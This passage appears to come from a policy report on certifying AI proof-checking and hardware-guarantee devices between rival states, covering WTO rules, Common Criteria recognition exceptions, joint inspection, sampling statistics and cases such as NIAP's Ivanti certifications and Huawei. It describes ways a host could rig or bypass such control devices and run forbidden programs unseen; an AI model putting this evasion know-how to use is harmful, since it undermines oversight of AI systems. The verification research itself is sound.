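Complaints had delayed the certification requirement by a year and greatly narrowed its scope, but China had not agreed to accept foreign certificates for these products. The smaller scope did not last. China's Cybersecurity Law reintroduced certification before commercial sale, and the first catalogue of products followed on 9 June 2017, as Inside Privacy's *Chinese Authorities Release Catalog of Network and Cybersecurity Products* (2017) reported. The 2023 announcement then abolished the procurement scheme, which the wider requirement had made redundant.

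### What the WTO rules ask

The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (WTO) sets the rules for technical regulations and conformity assessment, which includes testing and certification. A member must treat imported products no less favourably than domestic ones, and must not make its procedures stricter than necessary to be confident that a product complies.

Article 6 requires members to accept the results of foreign procedures "whenever possible", even if those procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that the procedures give equivalent assurance. Members may first want to discuss whether the foreign bodies are competent, and accreditation can serve as evidence of competence. The Agreement also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition and to let foreign bodies take part in their schemes.

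The importing state decides whether it is satisfied. If it distrusts a foreign laboratory, it can say so and test the product again, and a complainant would have to show that the distrust was unreasonable. That would be hard to show for a chip whose evaluation depends on expert judgement about attacks.

Members have further discretion on national security grounds. National security is a legitimate objective for regulation, and a member may cite it as a reason to depart from international guides on conformity assessment. A member also does not have to reveal information if it considers that doing so would harm its essential security interests.

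Government purchasing is mostly outside the Agreement. Article 1.4 leaves the specifications that government bodies set for their own purchases to a separate agreement on procurement, which binds only the countries that have joined it. China had not joined in 2009, as the Japan Machinery Center pointed out. By limiting its scheme to procurement, China gave up applying it to the commercial market, but WTO rules did little to constrain what remained.

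A member with a complaint usually starts by raising a "specific trade concern" in the committee that oversees the Agreement. Other members can support the concern, and the member whose rule is challenged replies. The committee cannot order a member to change its rule, and a concern can stay on the agenda for many years. The February 2021 list (WTO) still included China's requirements for information-security products and its 1999 encryption regulation.

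The next step is formal dispute settlement, in which a panel can rule against a government. But the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. Governments also seem reluctant to start such cases over security. Japan's trade ministry (METI, 2026) lists China's and Vietnam's cybersecurity and data rules among the issues it is pursuing through the WTO and bilateral talks and might take to a formal dispute. It lists other issues, such as one with South Korea over commercial ships, as disputes already under way.

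### Complaints in 2026 and the replies

The National Trade Estimate, the annual US report on foreign trade barriers, has a new section on AI infrastructure in its South Korea chapter (USTR, 2026). USTR complains that in May 2025 the Korean science ministry allowed only Korean companies to bid for a project to supply advanced AI chips and cloud services. It also reports that American cloud companies fear a new security framework from Korea's intelligence service will force them to keep most public-sector data on physically separate networks.

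A science ministry official told Asia Business Daily that the tender was restricted because of special circumstances (*What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea's Digital Barriers*, 2026). The trade ministry was more conciliatory, promising to keep consulting closely with the United States (Lee, *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns*, 2026). Neither ministry's reply included an offer to change the rules on encryption.

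India's tests have drawn similar criticism. The law firm ELP, in *Alerts & Updates* (2025), notes that the US objected in its previous year's report to mandatory domestic testing of telecom and other IT equipment. The Telecommunications Industry Association, in its *2026 NTE and Section 1377 Comments* (2025), urged the US government to resist requirements by China and others to disclose source code. IT for Change (2025), an Indian non-profit, replied to American criticism of India's digital rules in its own submission, describing the 2025 US report as an important precursor to the increased US tariffs on many countries.

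That remark points to a weakness in using trade complaints to check national certification. The United States is a competitor as well as a critic, and its report covers location data and cloud contracts alongside security tests. A government can therefore dismiss a fair technical objection as part of a sales campaign.

### Two national certificates for one device

National certification suits a state that is worried about what it imports. With AI proof-checking devices, a state also worries about the devices in other states' data centres. If China certified the devices in its own data centres and the United States did not accept those certificates, the American government would know no more about Chinese AI systems than before. The same would be true of China and American AI systems if China did not accept American certificates.

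Two rival states could agree to certify the same design separately and to use only devices with both certificates. Neither would then have to trust the other's evaluators, but the manufacturer would have to pay for two evaluations and disclose the design twice. National rules on cryptography could complicate the arrangement, as they do in South Korea. The device might need two sets of algorithms, which would give the evaluators more to examine.

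Disclosure might cause less trouble than it did in 2008. A proof checker is a small program with little commercial value, so its developers could publish it. But the layout of the chip and the design of its sensors are more sensitive, and a state that studied them for certification would also learn how to attack them.

Even two certificates would cover only the design and the samples that each laboratory received. An American laboratory could not tell from its samples whether the units in a data centre near Beijing were the same or had been altered after delivery. Checking this would require one side to admit the other's inspectors, or both to admit inspectors from a joint organisation.

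## One international authority or joint inspection for AI proof-checking devices

If the United States and China agreed that large AI systems must obey a safety rule, each government would need the same evidence about the other's data centres, and neither would take the other's word. This is the argument for certification that no single state controls.

Mistakes would have serious consequences. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, points out that a state that limits its own AI while a rival does not could be at a strategic disadvantage. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) counts a trusted verification system among the most important ways to reduce the risks.

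Governments have taken only small steps so far. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). At their meeting in Shenzhen that November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Researchers are further ahead, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks to past cooperation for lessons on how the two countries could check each other's commitments.

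### A neutral authority or rival inspectors

An international authority would have its own evaluators and laboratories. States would fund and govern it together, and each would accept its certificates. In a joint inspection, two states would each send their own engineers to examine the design and some randomly chosen chips. Each state would reach its own conclusion, and the device would go into use only if both were satisfied.

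An international authority would suit countries that have no chip laboratories. Baker and colleagues also think that a data centre's owner would find it easier to trust a third party not to steal information or sabotage equipment. But a third party would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest a national verification office that employs citizens of third countries to interview staff.

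Joint inspection requires less trust, because each side relies only on evaluators it chose. It works best when two or a few sides can each take a modern chip apart. If the United States and China did the inspecting, other countries would have to assume that the two were unlikely to agree to hide the same flaw, which seems fairly safe.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for AI hardware that rivals could both trust. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. Petrie and colleagues would ideally have a trusted third party inspect AI projects and report only whether each one complies. They consider it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust to do this, so they propose using hardware instead.

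They would seal each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in an enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about what the AI chip has done. For example, it could confirm that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its keys and can permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

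The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, such as a ban on large training runs that have not passed a safety test. It would need regular software updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the AI chip if the owner did not install them.

This design differs from the device that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed because its rules cover things the processor can measure, and nobody has to supply a mathematical proof. But the guarantee processor could run a proof checker as one of its programs. The certification problem is also the same, since states would have to trust a small processor in a sealed box in a rival's data centre.

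The international side is the subject of a companion report, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They expect that states would eventually need some international body or forum to agree on a standard design, oversee production, decide which chips the rules cover, and keep a register of chips, chip factories and data centres. They discuss several ways to arrive at a design:

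- The body could adapt an existing security chip. This would be quick, but manufacturers built those chips for lower stakes and under commercial pressure, and a back door in a finished design can be very hard to spot.
- Rivals could design a new device together and justify every choice to each other. A choice that one side could not justify would arouse suspicion.
- Each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other.

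The last option would suit a proof-checking device particularly well, because a checker is small and outputs only yes or no. An American and a Chinese checker could sit side by side, and a program would run only if both accepted its proof. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the answers. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They hope the security measures would cost little compared with the AI chip, so that doubling their cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price would be bearable.

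Under this arrangement, neither side could secretly let a forbidden program through, but either could block a permitted one by making its own checker reject valid proofs.

Aarne and Petrie's international body comes closest to a certification authority, but they do not explain who would employ the evaluators, which written requirements a laboratory would apply, or who would issue and withdraw certificates. The other main proposals do not specify a certification procedure either. Baker and colleagues state that the design of institutions is not their focus. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals for AI agreements but does not cover institutions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names accredited third-party auditors as possible verifiers, but for American export controls, which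 the United States sets alone.

### The tachograph and its European root key

Many countries already trust the digital tachograph, a device in lorries that records how long a driver has been at the wheel so that authorities can enforce the rules on driving and rest times. Like a proof-checking device, it stays with the people it is meant to control, who may have good reason to falsify its records.

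The system depends on digital signatures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC Appendix 11* arranges the keys in three levels:

1. A European Certification Authority, for which the Commission is responsible, holds a single European private key.
2. It uses this key to certify the key of each participating country, and keeps a record of every key it certifies.
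3. Each country uses its own key to certify the keys inside tachographs and drivers' cards.

Spanish police who stop a Finnish lorry can therefore follow the signatures on its records up to the European key without knowing anything about Finland's authorities. *Appendix 11*, the British copy of these rules, also allows manufacturers to handle the tasks at the lowest level.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, runs the European authority. Bishop and Nordvik's *Digital Tachograph System European Root Policy* sets out the authority's rules for participating countries. Each country writes its own policy and submits it for approval. According to Traficom's *Second Generation Digital Tachograph* (2024), the European authority approved Finland's policy in April 2019.

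Countries outside the EU take part through the AETR, an agreement on the working hours of drivers in international road transport. A decision in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) sets out how these countries connect to TACHOnet, a network authorities use to exchange information on drivers' cards.

The central authority for tachographs only holds a key, approves policies and keeps records, while the participating countries deal with the individual devices. Laboratories evaluate the security of tachographs separately, under the technical domains that European states agreed for such products. A central body for AI could have a similarly narrow role, holding the key that identifies genuine proof-checking devices and leaving the examination to the states' own engineers.

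The comparison is limited because the Commission is an institution of a union to which many of the participating countries belong, and the United States and China share no such union. Whoever holds the root key can also refuse to certify a country's devices or certify fake ones. Countries might accept that risk for lorries, but for AI proof-checking devices, rivals would probably insist on a key that works only with the consent of several states.

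A signature also proves only which device produced a record. If somebody feeds a tachograph false signals from the wheels, it will sign a false record with a genuine key. Similarly, a proof-checking device could sign accurate reports while its owner ran a forbidden program on chips that bypassed it.

### Equipment that host and inspector can both trust

Nuclear arms control is a closer parallel to the relationship between the United States and China. Suppose one state declares that a sealed container holds a warhead, and another wants to confirm this by measuring the radiation. The measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design, so the first state can't simply show the other the results.

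Engineers therefore surround the instrument with an information barrier. The equipment compares the measurement with a threshold agreed by both states and shows only whether the result is above it. But a barrier that hides the secrets from the inspector also hides most of the evidence that the equipment works, so a dishonest host could build a box that shows a pass whatever it measures.

In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) studied this problem at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They call the host's check for leaks "certification" and the inspector's check for honesty "authentication". This use of "certification" is unrelated to Common Criteria certificates.

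The owner of an AI data centre and a foreign inspector would have similar worries:

| | Nuclear measuring equipment | Proof-checking device |
|---|---|---|
| The host's secrets | The design of the warhead | AI models, training data and code |
| What the host fears | The equipment stores or transmits the measurement | The device leaks secrets or gives a rival a way to shut down the chips |
| What the inspector fears | The equipment shows a green light whatever is in the container | The device accepts false proofs, or programs can run without it |
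| What the inspector may learn | Whether the measurement passes the agreed threshold | Whether the program or action had a valid proof |

Normally one side builds the equipment and the other examines it afterwards. IAEA inspectors usually bring their own equipment, which the host then checks. In other cases the host builds it and lets the inspector examine it only in limited ways. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors mostly made basic checks, such as whether a neutron detector responded to a test source.

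MacArthur and colleagues found that both sides want to be the last to examine the equipment in private, but only one can be. They proposed that the two sides design the equipment together, so both know what it should contain. The host would then check several copies. The inspector would pick one at random for the measurement and at least one other to take home and examine. The two sides would store the remaining copies under joint seals.

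The host is reassured because it has already checked every copy that the inspector could choose, and the inspector is reassured because the host can't predict which copy will go to the foreign laboratory. If the host rigs all ten copies, the laboratory is sure to receive a rigged one. If it rigs only one of the ten, there is a 90% chance that the inspector will use a different copy for the measurement.

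Each side has two reasons to behave well. Either can veto the design, so it has to satisfy both. Inspections are also usually reciprocal, so a host that obstructs an inspector can expect the same treatment when its own inspectors go abroad.

The method has had little practical testing. MacArthur and colleagues conceded that earlier projects had explored joint development without fully achieving it, and that how to carry out random selection in practice was poorly understood. Both sides must also guard the equipment between selection and measurement, or someone could swap the chosen copy for another.

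### One batch of AI chips, step by step

Suppose that China plans to install a batch of 10,000 modules in a data centre near Beijing. Each module contains an AI chip and a proof-checking device in a sealed enclosure. American inspectors want to be sure that the devices are genuine, and Chinese inspectors will do the same in Virginia. Nobody has carried out such an inspection, but it could combine the Los Alamos method with the factory checks that Aarne and Petrie propose and the laboratory methods that Baker and colleagues describe:

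1. American and Chinese engineers design the device together. Neither side may add a part that the other doesn't fully understand. Both receive the complete documentation and an identical reference copy.
2. A factory makes the devices while representatives of both sides watch. They lock the equipment to the agreed design where possible, and an organisation other than the manufacturer tests every device.
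3. China examines the finished modules in private. It looks for hidden transmitters and remote off-switches, then seals the modules.
4. The American inspectors choose 50 modules at random and take them to a laboratory in the United States. The modules have never run a program, so they hold no Chinese secrets. Both sides cancel the cryptographic keys of these 50.
5. The laboratory removes the layers of each device one at a time and scans them with an electron microscope. The engineers compare the scans with the agreed layout, and then check that the layout produces the agreed circuit.
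6. Both sides test the installed devices together. Each side brings valid and false proofs that the other has not seen.
7. The data centre starts work, with seals and cameras on the equipment. Inspectors return at random times, compare modules with the register and look for signs of tampering.

The sixth step would be easier than its nuclear equivalent. MacArthur and colleagues saw no good way to keep the host from knowing which radioactive source was used to test their equipment. An inspector could test proof-checking devices with thousands of unfamiliar false proofs, although a rigged device might still accept one false proof that only its maker knew.

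The number of modules that the inspectors should take apart depends on what they fear. Aarne and Petrie suggest a random sample of about one in 1,000. If *p* is the share of modules in the sample and *n* is the number of rigged ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a batch of 10,000 this gives:

| Modules taken apart | 1,000 are rigged | 100 are rigged | 1 is rigged |
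|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one in 1,000) | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50 (one in 200) | 99% | 39% | 0.5% |

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises a rigged device when it sees one.

Sampling is therefore good at exposing large-scale fraud. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would need to rig many chips, and inspectors would probably notice. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected hardware. An affordable sample would probably miss that device, so the enclosure itself has to resist attack.

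The laboratory work is slow and destructive, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by stripping several copies down to different layers at once, or by scanning only the part of the chip that handles security. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so testing one in every 1,000 would destroy about 20,000 chips. Making the checker a separate part would be cheaper, because the laboratory could take the checkers apart and leave most of the AI chips intact.

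### Showing the design to a rival

Joint inspection, like separate national certification, shows the design to a state that may want to defeat the device. The manufacturer has to disclose more if the checker is built into the AI chip.

Aarne and Petrie reply that the most dangerous attackers are the states in the agreement, which would know how the system worked anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep out independent researchers who might find flaws. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source for the same reason. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips, so disclosure may do less harm than it seems. This group would publish some details of the verification system and keep others secret, so that a cheat could never be sure what the inspectors could detect.

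These replies work well for the proof checker itself but are less convincing for a company's newest AI chip, because the rest of the chip's design still has value after part of it is stolen.

*If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection. It argues that rivals probably won't agree to trust the same chip, because each would worry that the other's spy agency had slipped something into the design. It describes an approach in which states rely on physical inspection and use optical splitters to share data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system, which taps the network and controls the movement of information so that the two sides never have to trust the same chip.

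Monitoring AI chips with a network tap would avoid much of the work of joint certification, but a tap observes what the chips are doing and does not stop them. It could help an auditor discover a forbidden program. To block the program beforehand, a device has to sit between the program and the chip, and both sides must trust it there. States that are willing to detect forbidden programs only afterwards might reasonably choose monitoring instead.

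### Vetoes

If both sides must approve a design, either can delay it for years. Before the device is installed, this veto does little harm beyond the delay, because a state that rejects the device can also refuse the agreement.

A veto over later changes is more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way around the device and then refuses to approve any change to the rules, leaving only the other states bound by them. They propose that each version of the software expire after a few months, so that nobody can stay on an old version for ever. But then a state could threaten to let all the devices lock by refusing to approve a new version. To prevent this, they would let some of the states extend the current version without the others.

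This would keep the data centres running but also keep a version with a known flaw in use for longer. It might be better to let a safety device lock, at least for the largest AI systems. Governments would probably resist that if hospitals or armed forces depended on the same chips.

### Where the chips come from

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. They see this concentration as an advantage because inspectors could follow every new chip from a small number of factories.

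China may see it differently, because these companies are based in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. A Chinese inspector in a Taiwanese factory would watch a process that American companies and their partners understand better. A separate proof-checking device would help here too, because a small checker does not need the most advanced factory. Each side could make its own, and both could go in the enclosure.

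A state that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement by producing chips without the device. Aarne and Petrie expect this to take time, during which the others could react. They also model when leaving would pay. They set the value of the agreement at 1 for each of two rivals, and the value of losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Breaking the agreement does not pay as long as

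*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* < 1

where *W* is the value of winning the race, *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first state to break away would win if there were no catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the state would need a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much, 56% is enough.

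The result depends heavily on values that nobody can measure, and a government that badly wants to dominate will not be deterred. But inspection helps in the model because the sooner a rival notices rigged or missing chips, the smaller the head start and the lower *q*.

### Who could do the work

No existing body is ready to certify such devices for rival powers. The IAEA has experience running inspections, but its expertise is in nuclear material. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that there may be no organisation that every party would trust with a detailed view of its AI programme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as possible now, but labour-intensive. However, it also cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the highest level of assurance, which includes short-notice visits and destructive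 tests of hardware samples, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Many of the necessary skills exist. Baker and colleagues note that chip companies already take chips apart to investigate failures and settle patent disputes. European laboratories attack smartcard chips professionally. But there is no organisation that could bring such people together and that both the United States and China would let into their data centres.

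Joint inspection could begin without an international authority, because each government can send its own specialists. The authority could start as a small office that keeps the register and holds the root key, then hire evaluators later if states came to trust it. Aarne and Petrie expect such a body to adopt an interim standard based on existing technology while it works on a better one.

Even this would require a political decision that no government has made. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with extensive verification, acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. The hardware is not ready either. Petrie and colleagues think that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years to develop. They suggest that states could practise verification together with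 even a few prototypes. This practice could also show whether American and Chinese engineers would agree on what the same scanned chip contains.

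## How much recognition survives the national-security exceptions

Until rivals set up joint inspection, states that want to rely on each other's proof-checking devices would have to build on their existing recognition agreements. The worldwide Arrangement and SOG-IS both let a member refuse a valid certificate when recognising it would conflict with the law or when the product would protect classified information. Some of the most powerful AI systems are likely to fall under one of these exceptions.

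### Two grounds for refusal

Both agreements put the exceptions in Article 3, in nearly the same words. A member may refuse to recognise a certificate if:

- recognition would be inconsistent with "applicable national, international or European Community law or regulation"; or
- a buyer is considering the product for a use that involves protecting information with a security classification or an equivalent marking.

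If a member refuses recognition because of classified information, the refusal applies "in respect of that application only". This phrase already appears in an early text of the Arrangement on the Common Criteria website and in SOG-IS's *Accord SOG IS de 1999* (1999). A member can therefore refuse to recognise a foreign firewall's certificate for a network that carries secret files, but must still recognise it for an ordinary office network.

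The exception for conflicts with a member's law is not limited to particular uses. If a statute bars a product from the whole market, the member can refuse its certificate for every use. The statute can be newer than the agreement, so a parliament can create the conflict by passing a law.

Article 3 of SOG-IS leaves members free to make separate agreements for some sensitive government systems, and the preamble of the worldwide Arrangement has a similar provision. The two agreements differ more in what a state loses by refusing a certificate. Refusing one for a smartcard chip under SOG-IS can mean losing the benefit of a level 7 evaluation, while under the Arrangement it usually means losing only a level 2 result.

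The EUCC, which has largely replaced SOG-IS, has an exception too. Its legal basis, the EU's Cybersecurity Act, leaves defence and national security to the member states.

Article 3 doesn't require a member to announce a refusal or give reasons, so nobody can count how often governments use the exceptions. By contrast, a member that stops recognising a certificate after a dispute under Article 11 must notify the committee. Under the Franco-German agreement on quick evaluations, ANSSI and BSI publish the kinds of product they refuse, such as smart meters in Germany's case, so a manufacturer can check whether its product is excluded before paying for an evaluation.

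### One device and three buyers

Suppose the Dutch scheme certifies a proof-checking device, and three organisations in Canada want to use it. Under the worldwide Arrangement, Canada's position would be different for each:

| Buyer | Possible ground for refusal | What Canada must still recognise |
|---|---|---|
| A bank with an AI system that handles customers' accounts | None, unless a law bars the device or its maker | The certificate, for this use |
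| A ministry with an AI system that reads classified files | Classified information | The certificate, for the ministry's unclassified systems |
| A military AI laboratory | Classified information, for most of its systems | The certificate, for any unclassified system that no law covers |

The bank's data is confidential but has no government classification, so Canada has no grounds to refuse to recognize the device's certificate, however much damage a failure would do. The bank can still decide not to buy the device, because recognition does not oblige it to.

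At the ministry, whether the exception applies depends on the files involved. If the ministry also uses the device to control an AI system that answers letters from the public, Canada must recognise the certificate for that use.

The military laboratory is harder to classify. Article 3 covers any application that involves protecting classified information, which probably includes a proof-checking device inside a classified system. The manufacturer could argue that the device does not protect such information, because it decides which programs may run and does not necessarily keep anything secret, but no court would hear that argument.

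The classified-information exception depends on how secret the information is, not on how much harm a failure could cause. Secrecy matches potential harm fairly well for firewalls, but less well for AI. A company's most advanced model may be unclassified and still be one of the most dangerous systems in the country, while a classified translation tool may be fairly harmless.

### What the United States requires of foreign products

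The US rules for sensitive government systems are a good test of how much a foreign certificate is worth in practice. The main rule is Policy No. 11 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSP 11), reissued in February 2025. It requires agencies to choose commercial products for national security systems from the Product Compliant List, according to *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025). The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs, keeps the list and is the American certification body for the Common Criteria.

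The definition of national security systems covers systems that hold classified information, systems used for intelligence work or for commanding military forces, and equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The US rule therefore goes further than the exception for classified information in Article 3. For an unclassified weapons component, the United States would have to cite a conflict with its own rules, or say that it recognises the certificate but chooses not to buy the product. The Arrangement is not legally binding, so the United States does not have to state which reason applies.

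A foreign certificate can still help a product get onto the list. The NSA says that NIAP can recognise an evaluation by another member's scheme if the laboratory used a NIAP-approved protection profile. The product must comply with the profile exactly.

A proof-checking device with a level 6 certificate would therefore stay off the list if no approved profile covered it. States that wanted to sell such devices to the US military would first have to get the NSA to approve a profile.

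American evaluations also place conditions on cryptography. According to atsec's *What NIAP's Latest CAVP Mapping Means for CNSA Compliance*, American laboratories evaluating products under the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria must follow a table based on the Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) suite, a set of algorithms chosen for national security systems. The table overrides the protection profiles, so even if a profile allows AES-128, a common encryption algorithm with a relatively short key, a manufacturer cannot select it unless the table allows it.

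Laboratories abroad can still evaluate products with other algorithms. But to get onto the US list, such a product must have a "CNSA-only" mode that restricts it to the algorithms in the American CNSA suite, and its manual must explain how to turn this mode on. NIAP checks both before listing the product. According to a later notice from atsec, compliance with the suite becomes mandatory in 2027.

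Other members have adapted to the American requirements. *Scheme Note 21* (2019), from Sweden's certification body CSEC, sets out a separate procedure for manufacturers that want to be on the US list. A Swedish evaluation can save a manufacturer from repeating the work in the United States if it follows an American-approved profile. Manufacturers accept the American requirements because the US government is such a large customer. They might ignore a small country that set its own conditions.

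### The second list for classified data

Agencies that want to protect classified data with commercial products must choose from a second, narrower list, the NSA's *CSfC Components List*. The NSA adds a product only after NIAP has listed it, whether an American or a foreign laboratory tested it. The NSA also requires some security functions that are optional for NIAP's list, and the manufacturer must sign an agreement with the NSA.

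The agency then has to do more work of its own:

1. It combines the products in layers, following one of the NSA's reference designs. For example, data may travel through two encrypted tunnels, one inside the other.
2. The two layers come from different manufacturers, or from one manufacturer that can show that their code is significantly different.
3. The agency assesses the supply chain of each component.
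4. It registers the whole system with the NSA and normally renews the registration every year.

The NSA protects classified data with two layers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to get through the other. The protection therefore does not depend on any single certificate, even an American one.

The programme is poorly suited to cooperation between states. An agency may use it to exchange classified data with foreign partners only if the United States owns and operates all the components. The NSA is exploring letting the partner run its own side. In an AI agreement between rivals, each state would care most about the equipment in the other's data centres.

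### Two certified products with known flaws

Strict national rules don't guarantee that a country's own list is sound. In September 2025 the US Defense Department's Office of Inspector General reported on how NIAP had certified two products from the software company Ivanti. Connect Secure lets staff reach their organisation's network over the internet, and Policy Secure controls which users and devices may join a network.

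| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 and 6 October 2023 | The laboratory searches public records for known vulnerabilities |
| 15 December 2023 | The laboratory finishes its evaluation reports |
| 10 January 2024 | Ivanti discloses two new vulnerabilities, one of them critical |
| 19 January | CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, orders other civilian agencies to mitigate them |
| 29 January | The NSA issues its own emergency directive |
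| 6 February | The laboratory searches again and retests the products with Ivanti's patches |
| 8 February | Ivanti discloses a fifth vulnerability |
| 23 February | NIAP certifies both products |
| 14 May | The auditors warn NIAP |
| 30 July 2025 | Both products are still on the list |

NIAP's officials said they had not known about the fifth vulnerability, or that Ivanti had replaced its first patches because attackers were still exploiting the flaws. They had access to the portal where the NSA distributes its directives, but no rule required them to check it before certifying a product.

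The instructions in the NSA's directive to agencies are blacked out in the published report, but elsewhere the auditors refer to a vulnerability so serious that agencies had to disconnect the affected products "immediately and indefinitely". One part of the NSA had apparently certified products that another part had told agencies to disconnect.

The auditors also found that nobody had tested the main function of Connect Secure. Ivanti sells it as a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote users, but chose to have it evaluated against the profile for network devices rather than the one for VPNs. This was unusual, since more than 97% of the VPN products on the list had been evaluated against a VPN profile. The list did not clearly show which features the laboratory had left out.

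NSA officials said they had no policy that allowed NIAP to remove a product. The auditors replied that, under NIAP's own manual, its director was already supposed to withdraw a certificate when a product no longer met the criteria. NIAP eventually removed the versions it had certified in February 2024, but kept listing newer versions that it had certified in June 2025, during the audit.

The auditors made six recommendations. When they published, NIAP had completed one and agreed on how to carry out four more. The recommendation to remove all versions of the two products was still unresolved. NIAP had also tightened some rules during the audit. For example, in February 2025 it began requiring manufacturers to choose a profile that covers a product's core feature.

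The case concerns only two products, so it can't show how reliable the rest of the list is. But it weakens the argument that a state gains security by trusting only its own list.

Foreign governments had a stake in this too, because products that NIAP certifies also go on the Arrangement's worldwide list. The vulnerabilities were public, but the NSA's instructions were not, and the full version of the auditors' report is marked as not releasable to foreigners. SOG-IS members likewise have to share information only as far as their national laws allow. National security can therefore limit what members tell each other about a faulty product, as well as which certificates they recognise.

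### Huawei and the limits of testing

In the American scheme, a legal ban overrides a technical result. NIAP will not certify a product for national security systems if a statute, executive order or directive prohibits its use there, and it may refuse to begin an evaluation if a ban is pending. The best-known target of such bans is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment.

Laboratories in the Arrangement's member states still evaluate Huawei's products. In May 2024 TrustCB, which runs the Dutch scheme, listed two of them as under evaluation at level 4, with additional checks on Huawei's procedures for repairing flaws. They were software for controlling wireless networks and MindSpore, which developers use to build and train AI models. TrustCB was also evaluating an operating-system kernel from another Chinese company, Beijing SmartChip, at level 5. A product under evaluation may still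 fail, but Chinese companies can apply for certificates under the Arrangement even though China does not belong to it.

Britain went further than certification with Huawei's equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to examine the equipment it supplied to British networks. Huawei paid for the centre, but its staff had British security clearances, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior official of the intelligence agency GCHQ supervised it. The staff could read Huawei's source code and kept examining its products year after year, whereas a certificate covers a single version of a product.

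In its 2019 report, the board said it could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. The software for one base station contained 70 full copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four versions. The evaluators also had trouble confirming that Huawei had built the software running in British networks from the source code they had read. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

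Despite these findings, the British government still allowed Huawei a limited role in January 2020, keeping it out of the most sensitive parts of the network and limiting its share of the rest. The United States then cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer be confident about the security of Huawei's products, which the company would have to redesign with other components. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

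Many governments objected instead to China's power over its companies. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, though Huawei has repeatedly denied that it would spy for the government. A laboratory can test how a product behaves today, but it cannot determine whether the manufacturer would later send out a harmful update if ordered to.

Both sides would have this worry about proof-checking devices. An American manufacturer is also subject to its government's orders, so China could reject its device on the same ground, whatever certificates the device had.

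### The EU's retreat from naming countries

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to put objections of this kind into law. Its revision of the Cybersecurity Act would have let it designate foreign countries as sources of cybersecurity risk (Kitson 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). Suppliers with ties to a designated country could then have counted as high-risk, and the EU could have excluded them from essential infrastructure.

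The Commission wanted operators to phase out equipment from high-risk suppliers within 36 months. According to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, which cites Reuters, member states wanted the deadline to depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

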